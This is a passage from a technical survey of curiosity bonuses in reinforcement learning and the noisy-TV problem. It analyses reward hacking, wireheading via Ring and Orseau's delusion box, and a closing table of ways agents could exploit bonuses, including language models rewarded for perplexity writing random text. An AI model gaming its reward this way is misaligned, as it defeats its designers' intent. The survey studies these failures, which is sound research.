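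Dai and colleagues use PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that trains a critic alongside the language model. The critic estimates how likely a partly written answer is to turn out correct. They give the critic several output heads, each trained on a different random part of the data, and use the standard deviation of the heads' estimates as the bonus. The heads predict the reward rather than the next observation, so they disagree only about whether an answer will succeed.

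The second bonus rewards an answer that the language model itself considered unlikely. For an answer of T tokens (words or parts of words), it is

B = −(1/T) × Σ log p(token | question and earlier tokens)

This is the average surprisal, and its exponential is the answer's perplexity. Although it is also called "curiosity", it involves no disagreement among models and is closer to Schmidhuber's original reward for prediction error, applied to the model's own output.

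A language model could raise its perplexity simply by writing random text. A model that chose uniformly among 150,000 tokens would have an average surprisal of 11.9. Dai and colleagues warn of this kind of reward hacking and therefore cap the bonus:

total reward = r + ω × min( |r|/κ, α × B )

Here r is the reward for correctness, κ sets the cap, α rescales the surprisal, and ω is a weight that falls during training. If wrong answers score 0, the cap is also 0, so random text gets no reward. If wrong answers score −1, random text can reduce the penalty but can't make the reward positive, as long as ω is smaller than κ.

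GRPO weakens the cap's protection because it scores each answer relative to its group. Suppose all four answers to a question are wrong and score −1, with κ = 2 and ω = 1. Three ordinary answers get a bonus of 0.1, and an answer of random text reaches the cap of 0.5. Their totals are −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.5. GRPO subtracts the average and divides by the standard deviation, which gives the random text a score of 1.73. A single correct answer among three wrong ones would get the same score if there were no bonuses. If one of the other three answers were correct, the random text would score below the average, so the problem only arises when every answer in the group is wrong.

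Dai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter model and averaged its accuracy over four mathematics benchmarks. With GRPO, adding the perplexity bonus raised the average from 48.2% to 50.6%. The gain required reducing the bonus during training. When ω stayed constant, accuracy remained at 48.2% and the randomness of the model's output kept fluctuating. This suggests that the bonus was leading the model away from correct answers late in training, though it doesn't show that the model was writing random text.

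Rewarding disagreement among 16 value heads raised the average with PPO from 46.5% to 48.6%. Using two heads made almost no difference, and using four worked about as well as using 16. This bonus should also be harder to exploit. Random text is almost always wrong, so once the heads have trained on enough of it, they should all predict failure and stop disagreeing. Until then, the bonus may still push the model toward random text, because the heads disagreed more about unfamiliar kinds of questions than about those in the training set.

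## Estimating the noise and subtracting it

Disagreement requires several models. Another group of methods uses one forward model, estimates how much of its prediction error is noise, and pays the agent only for the rest:

r_t = e_t − estimated noise floor

With a perfect estimate of the noise floor, the agent's first visit to box B earns 0.25 and its first flip of the coin in box C earns nothing. Later flips earn a little, because the tally strays slightly from 1/2. But the agent has to estimate the noise floor, usually from the same errors that the estimate is meant to correct.

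### Subtracting the model's own uncertainty

The agent's prediction already implies an estimate of the noise. If the agent believes that a box shows a 1 with probability p, it should expect a squared error of p(1 − p). On a first visit p is 1/2, so the expected error is 0.25, and the actual error is also 0.25 for either box. Subtracting the expected error from the actual error leaves zero, so the agent has no reason to open box B.

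The bonus gets worse on later visits. After n visits to box B, the error is 1/(n + 2)² and p(1 − p) is (n + 1)/(n + 2)², so the bonus is −n/(n + 2)². For the coin, the expected bonus is n/(2(n + 2)²).

| Earlier visits n | Box B, true floor | Coin, true floor | Box B, p(1 − p) | Coin, p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.111 | 0.028 | −0.111 | 0.056 |
| 2 | 0.0625 | 0.031 | −0.125 | 0.0625 |
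| 3 | 0.04 | 0.03 | −0.12 | 0.06 |
| 8 | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.08 | 0.04 |

An agent that subtracted p(1 − p) would lose reward by studying box B, because its predictions there turn out better than it expects and it subtracts too much. It would gain reward by flipping the coin, because a few flips make it slightly overconfident and it subtracts too little.

The quantity p(1 − p) measures the agent's uncertainty from all sources, while the noise floor is only the uncertainty that would remain after learning. The agent therefore needs to learn a separate estimate of the noise floor from experience. Early on, this estimate can also include error that learning would remove, since a large error on an unfamiliar transition looks like noise until the model has had a chance to improve.

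### Aleatoric mapping agents

In *How to Stay Curious while avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2022), Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues gave the forward model two outputs, or heads. One predicts the next observation, μ, and the other predicts the variance, σ², of each number in that observation. The heads share their lower layers. Both depend on the current observation and action, so the noise estimate can differ between transitions. Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal had developed this kind of network for computer vision in 2017.

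For each predicted number, the network minimises

L = (o − μ)² / σ² + λ log σ²

A large σ² reduces the first term, so the network can lower its loss on an unpredictable transition by predicting a high variance. The second term stops it from predicting a high variance everywhere. The bonus is

r_t = ‖ o_{t+1} − μ ‖² − η × (sum of the predicted variances)

The ratio of η to λ determines how much the agent subtracts. Suppose the expected squared error on some number is E. The loss is lowest when σ² = E/λ, so once the variance head has caught up, the average bonus is

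E × (1 − η/λ)

When η and λ are both 1, the bonus averages zero. Raising η to 2 lowers the average to −E, so the agent loses reward by watching a television.

But E contains error from ignorance as well as noise. A variance head that adjusted instantly would cancel the bonus for learnable transitions too. The agent gets a bonus for a discovery mainly because its variance estimate hasn't yet risen to match the error there. The bonus is therefore closer to a measure of unexpectedly large error than of epistemic uncertainty.

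Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that their method may not remove exactly the part of the error due to noise. They also warn that the variance estimates become less reliable as the agent moves into unfamiliar territory. This is a problem for an exploration bonus because if the network overestimates the noise in a new room, the agent gets little reward for exploring it.

### Agents that the television trapped

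In the handwritten-digit test, the bonuses for random and predictable transitions became equal. The more informative tests gave the agent control of the noise.

In MiniGrid, the noisy TV was an otherwise useless action that replaced about half of the agent's next observation with random numbers. The aleatoric mapping agent (AMA) explored almost as well with the TV as without it. RND explored well without the TV but poorly with it. An agent rewarded for disagreement within an ensemble of models explored successfully in both cases.

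The ensemble did not repeat its success in *Super Mario Bros.* and *Space Invaders*. Mavor-Parker and colleagues added a television to both games, in the form of an action that filled the next frame with copies of a random photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images. They trained each agent on its bonus alone, with five runs per method. Without the television, AMA nearly matched plain prediction error on pixels, and RND and inverse-dynamics features did better than both. With the television, AMA did much better than every other method, including the ensemble.

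They suggest that RND and ensembles fail when a source of noise can show a very large number of unfamiliar images. A further test in *Mario* supports this. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues replaced the photographs with random pixels, which have even more possible patterns, the ensemble did considerably worse, and AMA was again the only method that didn't fail badly. AMA's score declined late in training, but longer runs of the other methods showed a similar decline. Mavor-Parker and colleagues attributed the decline to boredom with familiar parts of the level.

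One trap was already in the Atari game *Bank Heist*, where the player drives through mazes robbing banks. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves one maze and enters another. An agent with inverse-dynamics features learned to keep leaving and entering mazes while dropping dynamite, whose explosions it also couldn't predict. Adding a variance head to the same features prevented this.

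The pixel version of AMA learned not to rob banks. The police don't chase a player who robs none, so it could drive around undisturbed for very long episodes. Four of its five runs explored well or extremely well, and the fifth stopped exploring.

The score would have been a misleading measure of these agents. In an earlier version of the paper, Mavor-Parker and colleagues report that the trapped agent scored highly because banks sometimes reappeared on top of its car. Its coverage of the maze fell sharply as its score rose.

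### How much to subtract

AMA's resistance to noise depends on η and λ. The table lists the settings that Mavor-Parker and colleagues tried, ordered by η/λ. The results are the furthest distance reached in *Mario* and the number of new states visited in MiniGrid.

| Environment | η | λ | η/λ | Without television | With television |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mario* | 2 | 10 | 0.2 | 1,092 | 451 |
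| *Mario* | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 568 | 516 |
| *Mario* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 725 | 814 |
| *Mario* | 2 | 1 | 2 | 616 | 715 |
| *Mario* | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 598 | 641 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 44 | 3 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 1 | 1 | 85 | 5 |
| MiniGrid | 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 100 | 70 |
| MiniGrid | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 100 | 92 |
| MiniGrid | 2 | 0.1 | 20 | 115 | 107 |

The pattern fits the formula for the average bonus. Low ratios leave part of the noise in the bonus, and the television harms exploration most at those ratios. In MiniGrid, however, the agent visited only 5 new states even at a ratio of 1, which should have removed all of the noise. Mavor-Parker and colleagues found that the network tended not to predict high variances from MiniGrid's sparse observations, so they lowered λ to compensate. They also limited the bonus to between 0 and 1, because the network sometimes overestimated the noise.

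These settings are easier to choose when the noise is known in advance. In the MiniGrid experiments, each method's learning rate and bonus scale were tuned on runs with and without the television. This makes the comparison fair, but an agent entering a new environment can't be tuned beforehand on the distractions it will encounter there.

Subtracting too much has a cost of its own, because a noisy place may lie on the way to somewhere worth exploring. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) proposes a bonus that makes an exception for such places:

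r = V_epi − λ log( 1 + [V_ale − α × V_ahead]₊ / σ₀² )

V_epi is the estimated novelty, V_ale the estimated noise and V_ahead the novelty the agent expects to find within a few steps. The brackets turn negative values into zero. If enough novelty lies ahead, the agent receives no penalty for the noise. Otherwise the penalty grows with the logarithm of the noise, so very noisy places don't produce enormous penalties. With λ and σ₀² set to 1 and nothing new ahead, noise of 9 gives a penalty of 2.3 and noise of 99 gives a penalty of 4.6. To use this formula, the agent still has to distinguish novelty from noise.

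### Explaining an outcome afterwards

Jarrett, Tallec and colleagues (2022), in *Curiosity in Hindsight*, avoid estimating the amount of noise. In their example, someone bets that a hidden die will show a 6 and loses. The person couldn't have predicted the loss, but can work out afterwards that the die must have shown 1 to 5. Given that roll, the loss follows from the rules. Someone who didn't know the rules couldn't explain the loss even afterwards.

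Their agent therefore earns a bonus for outcomes that it can't explain in hindsight. They treat every transition as the result of a fixed rule with a hidden random input z:

next state = f(state, action, z)

A generator network takes the whole transition, including its outcome, and estimates z. A second network, the reconstructor, uses the state, the action and z to reconstruct the outcome. The reconstructor's squared error is the first part of the bonus.

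The generator could defeat this by copying the outcome into z. The reconstructor would then have no error anywhere, and the agent would have no reason to explore. So z also has to be independent of the state and action: knowing where the agent was and what it did should give no clue to z. The second part of the bonus measures any violation:

log( p(z | state, action) / p(z) )

Suppose the agent opens the three boxes equally often and z copies the digit. In box B, z is always 1, although it is 1 only half the time overall. The second part of the bonus is therefore ln 2, or about 0.69, for box B. It is zero for the coin, because z is 1 half the time there too.

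A better z is a fair coin flip in every box. In box C, z equals the digit. In boxes A and B, the generator draws z at random and the reconstructor ignores it. Now z is independent of the box, and the reconstructor can be right every time. The agent earns a bonus for box B until it learns what the box contains, either through the reconstruction error or through the digit leaking into z.

Jarrett and colleagues prove that, if the reconstruction term is weighted heavily enough, the full bonus is never smaller than the KL divergence between the true world and the learned model. The bonus also falls to zero when the networks can represent the world and have learned it perfectly. Prediction error has the first property but not the second. The required weight depends on quantities the agent doesn't know, and the experiments weighted both terms equally, so the proof is better read as a motivation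 for the method than as a guarantee about the agents they tested.

In practice, a third network estimates the second term by trying to pick the real z from a batch that includes values from other transitions. This estimate is a lower bound on the true term and cannot exceed log K, where K is the number of candidates. If the estimate is too low, the generator can put predictable information into z without the agent receiving a bonus for it, which weakens the reward for real discoveries.

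Jarrett and colleagues checked for such leaks in *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions. Predictions from z alone were less accurate than those from the state and action, and predictions from all three were the most accurate. They conclude that some information does leak, but that the independence term removes much of it.

### Hindsight in games

The hindsight version builds on BYOL-Explore, a 2022 method that rewards prediction error in features it learns by predicting its own later representations. The first test was a small maze in which the agent saw only a 5-by-5 area around itself and had to get past four blocks. When the blocks moved at random, BYOL-Explore hardly got beyond the first two, while the hindsight version and RND explored the whole maze.

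The agents then faced a layer of random pixels that appeared whenever they stood idle. BYOL-Explore kept choosing to stand idle, and RND's performance also dropped sharply. The version with hindsight explored as well as it did without noise. In the earlier test, where random pixels appeared regardless of its actions, it had needed slightly longer to adapt.

In *Montezuma's Revenge* with sticky actions and no game reward, BYOL-Explore made almost no progress, while the hindsight version reached most of the rooms. Without sticky actions, the two did about equally well. The second result is useful because learning progress and AMA can lose some performance when there is no noise to avoid.

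Jarrett and colleagues also tested noise that a representation can't easily ignore. They added a random value to every pixel of *Montezuma's Revenge*, and these values drifted from frame to frame by amounts that depended on the agent's action. Hindsight was again less affected by the noise than BYOL-Explore.

Each of these tests used about three runs. In ten difficult Atari games with sticky actions, hindsight improved the score in a large majority, but each game had only one run. Hindsight scored far higher than BYOL-Explore in *Bank Heist*, but the trapped agent described earlier also scored high there, so the game's score is a doubtful measure of exploration. Because the main comparison throughout is with BYOL-Explore, it remains unclear whether hindsight beats other methods designed to resist noise.

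### Curiosity-Critic

Bhaskara and Wang arrive at the subtraction differently. They start with the reward they would ideally give, which is how much each training update reduces the model's error on everything the agent has visited so far.

r_t = Σ over past visits of ( error before the update − error after the update )

Computing this reward would mean re-testing the model on the agent's whole history at every step. But if the agent adds up these rewards over a training run without discounting, the intermediate errors cancel. Each visit then contributes the model's error at the time minus the final model's error on the same transition.

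Suppose a run consists of two visits to box B. The error is 0.25 before the first update, 0.111 after it and 0.0625 after the second. The first update earns 0.139. The second earns 2 × 0.049, or 0.097, because the history now contains two visits. The total is 0.236. With the shortcut, the first visit earns 0.25 − 0.0625 and the second earns 0.111 − 0.0625, for the same total of 0.236.

The two versions give the same total reward, but the shortcut gives more of it for the first visit and less for the second. An agent that discounts future rewards, or looks only one step ahead, could therefore behave differently under the two.

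Bhaskara and Wang use two approximations to turn the shortcut into a usable bonus. They replace the final model with one that has trained forever, and they average its error over the randomness of the transition. The reward becomes the current error minus this average, the noise floor.

This formula covers the earlier bonuses as special cases. Setting the floor to zero gives Schmidhuber's original prediction error, and setting it to the error just after one update gives one-step learning progress. The formula also covers errors measured in inverse-dynamics features, because it allows any measure of error.

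### Training the critic

To estimate the floor, Bhaskara and Wang train a small network they call the critic. It predicts an error, unlike the PPO critic, which predicts reward.

1. The agent visits a transition, and the world model makes an error of e on it.
2. The world model trains on that transition.
3. The agent measures the updated model's error on the same observation.
4. The critic trains to predict this new error from the state and action.
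5. The bonus is e minus the critic's prediction. In their experiment, negative values become zero.

A critic can learn faster than the world model because it predicts one number instead of a whole observation. It also combines information from many visits and similar places, so its estimate is steadier than a single measurement.

It does inherit a bias from one-step progress. The agent measures the new error on an observation that the world model has just learned from, so that error tends to be too low. Averaging removes the random variation in the target but not this bias, so even a critic that predicted the average error perfectly would underestimate the coin's noise floor.

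If the critic underestimates the noise somewhere, the agent keeps returning there, and the extra data correct the estimate. Bhaskara and Wang describe this as a self-correcting loop. An overestimate is harder to correct because it gives the agent no reason to return. Their agent moved at random 30% of the time, which would have brought it back occasionally.

### Nine agents on a grid

They tested the method on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. Each of the 450 cells in the left half shows a fixed pattern of 200 bits. Neighbouring patterns are shifted copies of one another, so learning one can help with the next. Each cell in the right half shows 200 new random bits on every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the boundary and can move up, down, left or right.

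The world model receives the agent's row and column and predicts the pattern. Every method trained the same kind of world model for 35,000 steps, with five runs each. The main measure was the model's average error on the learnable half, calculated as Euclidean distance. A model that predicted 0.5 for every bit would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or 7.07. The last column gives the share of the final 5,000 steps that the agent spent in the learnable half.

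| Bonus | Final error | Time in learnable half |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 ± 0.15 | about 0% |
| RND on the observation | 6.84 ± 0.21 | 1.3% |
| Visit count | 5.59 ± 0.79 | 58.7% |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 ± 0.40 | 32.2% |
| None (random walking) | 2.35 ± 0.38 | 42.6% |
| RND on the cell's position | 2.22 ± 0.11 | 52.8% |
| Critic, one stored value per cell | 1.91 ± 0.07 | 32.0% |
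| Critic, neural network | 1.86 ± 0.08 | 70.9% |
| Oracle, given the true noise floor | 1.74 ± 0.06 | 95.3% |

The agent rewarded for prediction error learned almost nothing about the learnable half. RND's results depended heavily on its input. When RND receives the cell's position, it behaves like a visit count that generalises, and its bonus fades everywhere. When it receives the random bits, almost every visit to the noisy half gives it a new input, and the agent stays there. An agent that sees only camera images is in the same situation as the one given random bits, unless it has another source of information about its position.

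The neural critic also learned fastest. Its world model's error fell below 3.0 after 13,400 steps, compared with 21,700 for RND on the position and 34,400 for one-step progress. The critic that stored a separate value for each cell took 25,300 steps, which suggests that sharing information between cells accounts for much of the speed. The two critics' final errors are too close to tell apart with five runs.

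On noisy cells, the neural critic's estimate came within 5% of the true floor by step 400. On learnable cells, where the true floor is zero, its estimate rose for about 500 steps and then fell only as the world model improved. The estimate included error that the world model could still learn to remove, which probably explains some of the gap between the critic's 70.9% and the oracle's 95.3%.

Time in the learnable half doesn't explain all the results. The visit-count agent spent more time there than the agent using RND on the position, yet its model ended up far worse. Bhaskara and Wang say it wasted visits on the noisy half, but the RND agent wasted more. The visit-count agent may have circled within a small part of the learnable half.

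The way the bonuses were scaled could have encouraged this. Each agent kept a value for every cell, starting at 3.0, and usually moved to the neighbour with the highest value. It first divided each bonus by a running estimate of that bonus's standard deviation. A bonus that hardly varies has a small standard deviation, so the division can make it much larger than 3.0, and the agent then prefers visited cells to untried ones. Visit-count bonuses change slowly and the prediction error on random bits is almost constant, so the scaling may have caused some of the damage to both agents, although the experiment didn't test this.

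Bhaskara and Wang call the grid "deliberately a toy" in their blog post because it isolates the effect of the reward. They haven't yet tested the critic on images or in larger environments. They also left out ensembles, one of the main alternatives for dealing with noise, saying they wanted to compare only rewards that a single world model can provide.

The layout also favours random walking, which beat four of the bonuses. There are no walls, and the learnable half begins one step from the start, so a random walker soon reaches it. In a maze with a long route to the learnable part, random walking would do much worse, and the critic would have to estimate the noise in places the agent had hardly visited.

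## Whether watching the television is reward hacking

An agent hacks its reward when it earns a high reward by doing something its designer didn't want. Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues listed this among five practical safety problems in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016). They described objectives with an easy solution that meets the written specification but defeats the designer's intent. In a standard example, an agent steering a boat in a racing game learned to circle and collect power-ups instead of following the track.

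An agent in front of a television resembles that boat. Whether its behavior is also reward hacking depends on what the agent is rewarded for and what the designer wanted. The agent is rewarded for prediction error, which is the proxy. The intended objective is either a better world model, which was Schmidhuber's aim, or wider exploration, which is what most people want when they add a bonus to a game. These two aims usually go together, though RND rewards only wider exploration.

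### Two formal definitions

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, compare two reward functions by how they rank policies. Let J_1(π) be the expected total that policy π earns under the first reward, and J_2(π) its total under the second. The pair is hackable if there are two policies π and π′ with

J_1(π) < J_1(π′) and J_2(π) > J_2(π′)

If the first reward is the proxy and the second is the true objective, switching from π to π′ raises the proxy reward but makes the outcome worse.

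The three boxes contain such a pair. Suppose an agent can make ten visits. The last column is the total error due to ignorance that remains across all the boxes, so lower is better.

| Ten visits | Expected total prediction error | Ignorance left at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Five to box B, five to the coin | 1.86 | 0.046 |
| All ten to the coin | 2.73 | 0.267 |

Spending every visit on the coin earns almost half as much again and leaves nearly six times the ignorance.

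Very few proxies pass this test. A policy's expected reward is a weighted sum of how often it visits each state and takes each action there. Skalse and colleagues use this to prove that, if the agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only when they rank all policies identically or when one of them gives every policy the same expected reward. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the proxy doesn't loosen this condition.

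Safe proxies are easier to find when the agent has a finite list of policies. In one example, a robot chooses which of three equally valuable rooms to clean. A proxy that rewards it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe. One that rewards it only for cleaning the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

Calling prediction error "hackable" therefore does little to distinguish it from learning progress and disagreement, which are probably hackable too. Skalse and colleagues stress that a hackable reward may never get hacked in practice. Their theorem also assumes a finite environment and a reward that depends only on the current state and action, whereas a curiosity bonus changes as the model learns. Strictly, the theorem covers the bonus only while the forward model is fixed. The comparison of two policies in the box example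 doesn't need the theorem.

Laidlaw and colleagues (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, set a different threshold. They start from a base policy, such as typical human driving for a self-driving car. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it does worse than the base policy on the true reward:

J_true(best policy for the proxy) < J_true(base policy)

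*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition less strict than the earlier one. Prediction error can meet the first condition, because on a first visit to each of the three boxes it has a correlation of 0.5 with the part of the error that the agent could learn to remove.

Whether the second condition is met depends on the experiment. A natural base policy is the same agent without a bonus. On Bhaskara and Wang's grid, the agent rewarded for prediction error ended with a far worse world model than a random walker, so its behaviour falls below the threshold. In the television maze, agents without a bonus never found the goal. No agent can do worse than that, so if reaching the goal is the true objective, the most famous case of watching television isn't reward hacking under this definition.

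### The case for the label

The argument for calling it reward hacking has four premises:

1. The designer pays for prediction error in order to get something else.
2. Some behaviour earns a lot of prediction error without producing that other thing.
3. Training leads the agent to such behaviour.
4. Earning a high proxy reward while failing at its purpose is what "reward hacking" means.

The first premise is hard to dispute, since nobody wants wrong predictions for their own sake. The second premise follows from the entropy argument, and the ten visits to the coin illustrate it.

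The agent in *Bank Heist* that kept driving in and out of mazes is better evidence for the third premise than slower learning in the television maze, because the behaviour it repeated produced the unpredictable events. The agent that fired its weapon until it ran out of ammunition is better evidence for the same reason. Slower learning isn't enough, because an agent can learn less efficiently without hacking anything.

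The fourth premise is a choice about words, and most of the objections are aimed at it.

### The case against

One objection is that the agent tampers with nothing. Its camera, its memory and the code that calculates its reward all work as intended. But Skalse and colleagues treat tampering as a special case of reward hacking. They cite a 2018 paper by Jan Leike and colleagues that separates reward tampering from reward gaming, in which the agent earns an inappropriately high reward and leaves the machinery alone. Watching television would be gaming. (Skalse and colleagues consider the distinction imprecise, because a reward function could penalise tampering whenever the state of the environment records its effects.)

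Another objection is that the designer chose the wrong quantity and the agent maximised it correctly. That is true, but it is also true of the boat. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give the example of a robot that is meant to explore. If it is rewarded for moving forward and avoiding obstacles, it soon discovers that driving in circles is optimal. They remark that, from its own perspective, such an agent is just doing its job. Because the objection applies to every accepted example of reward hacking, it can't exclude watching the television. It does suggest starting the repair with the reward, not the agent.

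The objection that no one specified a task is harder to answer. When an agent runs on curiosity alone, the designer hasn't specified a second reward, so J_2 doesn't exist until somebody supplies it. An observer could then call any unwelcome behaviour a hack. The curious *Pong* player that prolonged its rallies was hacking if the aim was to win, but doing well if the aim was to learn to return the ball. Calling a behaviour a hack therefore requires an objective that someone states before looking at the behaviour.

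The choice makes little difference for the television, because an agent that keeps watching random static neither improves its world model nor sees more of the world. Calling this reward hacking seems right in the sense of gaming, provided the agent is collecting the bonus from the noise.

### Finding noise and making it

Burda and colleagues single out action noise as a limitation of curiosity because an agent that produces the randomness itself can "reward itself without making any actual progress".

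State noise and action noise are alike under Skalse's definition, because in both cases a higher proxy goes with a worse result. A designer can get rid of state noise by moving the agent to a quieter room, but this doesn't get rid of action noise if the randomness comes from an action the agent also needs, such as firing a weapon or changing rooms.

An agent that repeatedly performs the specific action that triggers the noise is much more likely to have learned that the action earns reward than an agent that stands near a screen. The second agent may have stopped there because its policy has deteriorated.

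### The delusion box

Wireheading is a more extreme failure, in which an agent takes control of its own reward signal. The name comes from experiments that let rats stimulate the reward circuits in their brains. Ring and Orseau study it with an imaginary device, the delusion box, that sits between the world and the agent's senses. At each step the agent sends an ordinary action to the world and a short program to the box. The box applies the program to the world's output, and the agent observes only the result.

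They ask which of four ideal agents would use it.

- A reinforcement-learning agent programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1. It does so at the latest when its probability that the box exists exceeds 1/(2 − r̄), where r̄ is the average reward it expects without the box. With r̄ = 0.5, the threshold is 2/3.
- A goal-seeking agent programs the box to show the observations that count as success.
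- A prediction-seeking agent, which gets paid for correct predictions, replaces the world with a sequence it can predict perfectly.
- A knowledge-seeking agent gets paid for ruling out possible environments. Observations that it has programmed itself tell it nothing further about the world behind the box, so it won't use the box consistently.

Ring and Orseau call these results "statements" and support them with "arguments", giving proofs only where they could. Their argument about the fourth agent concerns a version that already knows the true environment, and they expect a learning agent to end up behaving similarly.

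Orseau explained the intuition in *Laurent Orseau on Artificial General Intelligence* (2013), an interview with MIRI, a research institute that studies risks from advanced AI. An agent can fake rewards by manipulating its environment, but it can't fake knowledge, because it already knows any information it would put there.

This depends on the agent being able to predict the observations it fakes. Ring and Orseau's ideal agent can work out what any program will output. In a practical curious agent, the predictions come from a forward model, a limited network separate from the policy. The policy could send the box a few lines of code that generate pseudorandom numbers, which the forward model couldn't predict. An agent rewarded for prediction error would then have a strong reason to use the box.

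Watching a real television isn't wireheading, because the television is part of the world and the agent sees it accurately. Some laboratory versions are closer to the delusion box. In the action-noise tests of Hou and colleagues, agents earned reward by triggering noise that replaced their true observations.

### Agents that seek knowledge in a random world

The knowledge-seeking agent of 2011 has a weakness that doesn't show up in the delusion box. Ring and Orseau assumed that the world is a deterministic program, where an improbable observation always eliminates some hypotheses, so the agent can pursue knowledge by pursuing improbable observations. This fails in a random world, because an observation can be improbable without eliminating any hypotheses. Orseau conceded in the interview that this agent "may stare at a detuned TV screen forever", and that one could well consider this self-delusion.

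*AIXIjs* (2017), a software demonstration of such ideal agents, explains the confusion with one formula. The agent's probability for an observation e is

ξ(e) = Σ w_ν × ν(e)

where w_ν is its belief in hypothesis ν, and ν(e) is the probability of e if that hypothesis is true. A low ξ(e) can come from uncertainty about which hypothesis is right or from noise within the hypotheses, and an agent paid for low values of ξ(e) doesn't separate them.

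Two versions of this agent differ in how much reward they can get from noise. One receives −ξ(e), which is never above zero, and the other receives −log ξ(e), which has no upper limit. Their average rewards are −0.5 and 0.69 for a fair coin, and almost 0 and 138.6 for a screen of 200 random bits. Both versions prefer the screen to the coin, and a sufficiently rich source of noise can keep either from exploring.

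In *Universal Knowledge-Seeking Agents for Stochastic Environments*, Orseau, Lattimore and Hutter (2013) rewarded information gain instead of improbability. The expected reward is the Jensen–Shannon divergence that MAX later used, with hypotheses weighted by the agent's belief in them, so the agent earns nothing from watching a screen when all its remaining hypotheses predict the same distribution of static. Orseau and colleagues show that their agent doesn't treat noise as information, avoids actions that lead to inescapable traps, and learns to predict even the results of actions it doesn't take.

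*AIXIjs* states the corresponding guarantee that, in general environments, the agent does as well in the long run as the best policy could, measured by its own reward. For the two agents that seek improbable observations, the guarantee holds only in deterministic environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that seeking entropy and seeking information are equivalent in those environments.

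These results rest on the strong assumptions that the agent has a countable list of hypotheses, one of which is exactly true, and that it updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule without error and plans perfectly. No computer can update and plan this way when the list contains every computable world. The standard of success is also weaker than it sounds, because an agent that has fallen into an inescapable trap counts as optimal from then on, so showing that an agent avoids traps takes a separate result.

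How much an agent can expect to learn from a coin depends on which hypotheses it considers. If it allows every possible bias, its total information gain grows without limit, though very slowly. If it considers only "always 1" and "fair coin", and finds them equally likely, it starts with ln 2, or 0.69 nats, of uncertainty, and the expected gain from all future flips together can't exceed that. In general, an agent's total expected gain is finite if its initial uncertainty is finite.

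No neural-network agent satisfies these assumptions. The reward in the theory isn't vulnerable to noise when an ideal agent maximises it. But an ensemble or a learned noise estimate only approximates that reward, and an agent can exploit the difference.

### How an agent could exploit the remedies

Every remedy for the noisy-TV problem is another proxy, and each gives an agent its own ways to earn reward without learning anything useful. The table separates observed behaviour from behaviour that has only been argued to be possible.

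| Bonus | Way to exploit it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Error in inverse-dynamics features | Trigger unpredictable events by acting | Observed in DMLab and *Bank Heist* |
| RND | Produce inputs that never repeat | Observed in grid worlds and language-model training |
| Disagreement | Seek inputs on which the models stay apart | Observed with a television added to two games |
| Error minus estimated noise | Stay where the estimate is too low | Observed in MiniGrid with some settings |
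| Error minus estimated noise | Keep moving to new sources of noise | Argument |
| Learning progress | Forget and relearn | Argument |
| Any bonus that shrinks with learning | Learn slowly | Argument |

In most of the observed cases, the experimenters had added the noise themselves. The exceptions are *Bank Heist*, DMLab and the language models that produced "novel garbage".

In the box example, an agent rewarded for learning progress could keep earning reward by forgetting what it learned. Suppose it learns box B over eight visits, reducing its error from 0.25 to 0.01 and earning a reward of 0.24. If it then forgets the box while training elsewhere, it loses no reward, and it earns another 0.24 by relearning the box. It averages 0.03 per visit for as long as the cycle continues, while the coin gives no reward.

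Whether deducting reward for forgetting solves the problem depends on how the agent counts repeat visits. Bhaskara and Wang start from an ideal reward that includes this deduction, because it adds up the change in error over every past visit. Suppose one visit is enough to learn box B completely. The first visit earns 0.25, forgetting deducts 0.25, and relearning earns 0.5, because the history now contains two visits to the box. Forgetting again deducts 0.5, and the next visit adds 0.75. The total after k visits is 0.25k, so the agent still gains by repeating the cycle. Counting each distinct transition once would hold the total at 0.25.

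An agent that learns more slowly gets more total reward whenever the reward depends on how much error is left. If each visit to box B halved the error, the prediction-error reward would total 0.5. If each visit removed a tenth of the remaining error, it would total 2.5. RND and disagreement behave similarly, but the total for learning progress is 0.25 at either speed. In the systems described so far, the designer sets the learning rate, so an agent could slow its learning only indirectly, for example by choosing experiences that interfere with one another.

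When the noise estimate is learned, the agent can gain reward from errors in it. The aleatoric mapping agent gains where its estimate is too low. If a new television has a noise floor of 0.25 and each visit closes half the gap between the estimate and the truth, the agent collects 0.25 + 0.125 + …, or 0.5, before the bonus runs out. A building full of different televisions would yield 0.5 for each one. Under Learning Progress Monitoring, the agent would gain from an overestimate of its past error, but only until the error model trained on the new results.

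Disagreement has another weakness when the agent trains its policy directly through the ensemble. This is much like searching for inputs that fool an image classifier, so it may find an odd input on which the models never agree instead of a place where they haven't learned enough. No experiment described here tests which is more common.

### Things that can be learned but aren't worth learning

All of these exploits rely on some flaw in how the agent measures learning. Even a perfect measure wouldn't help with a source that the agent can learn but has no reason to learn.

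A fourth object beside the three boxes could be a cabinet with an endless row of numbered drawers. The builder put a 0 or a 1 in each drawer at random, and the contents never change. An agent can memorise any drawer's contents perfectly, but that knowledge is useful only for predicting that drawer.

Each drawer is a new box B, so the noise floor is zero and every bonus in the box example pays for opening it:

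| Reward for opening a new drawer once | Amount |
|---|---|
| Prediction error, with or without the true noise floor subtracted | 0.25 |
| Learning progress | 0.139 |
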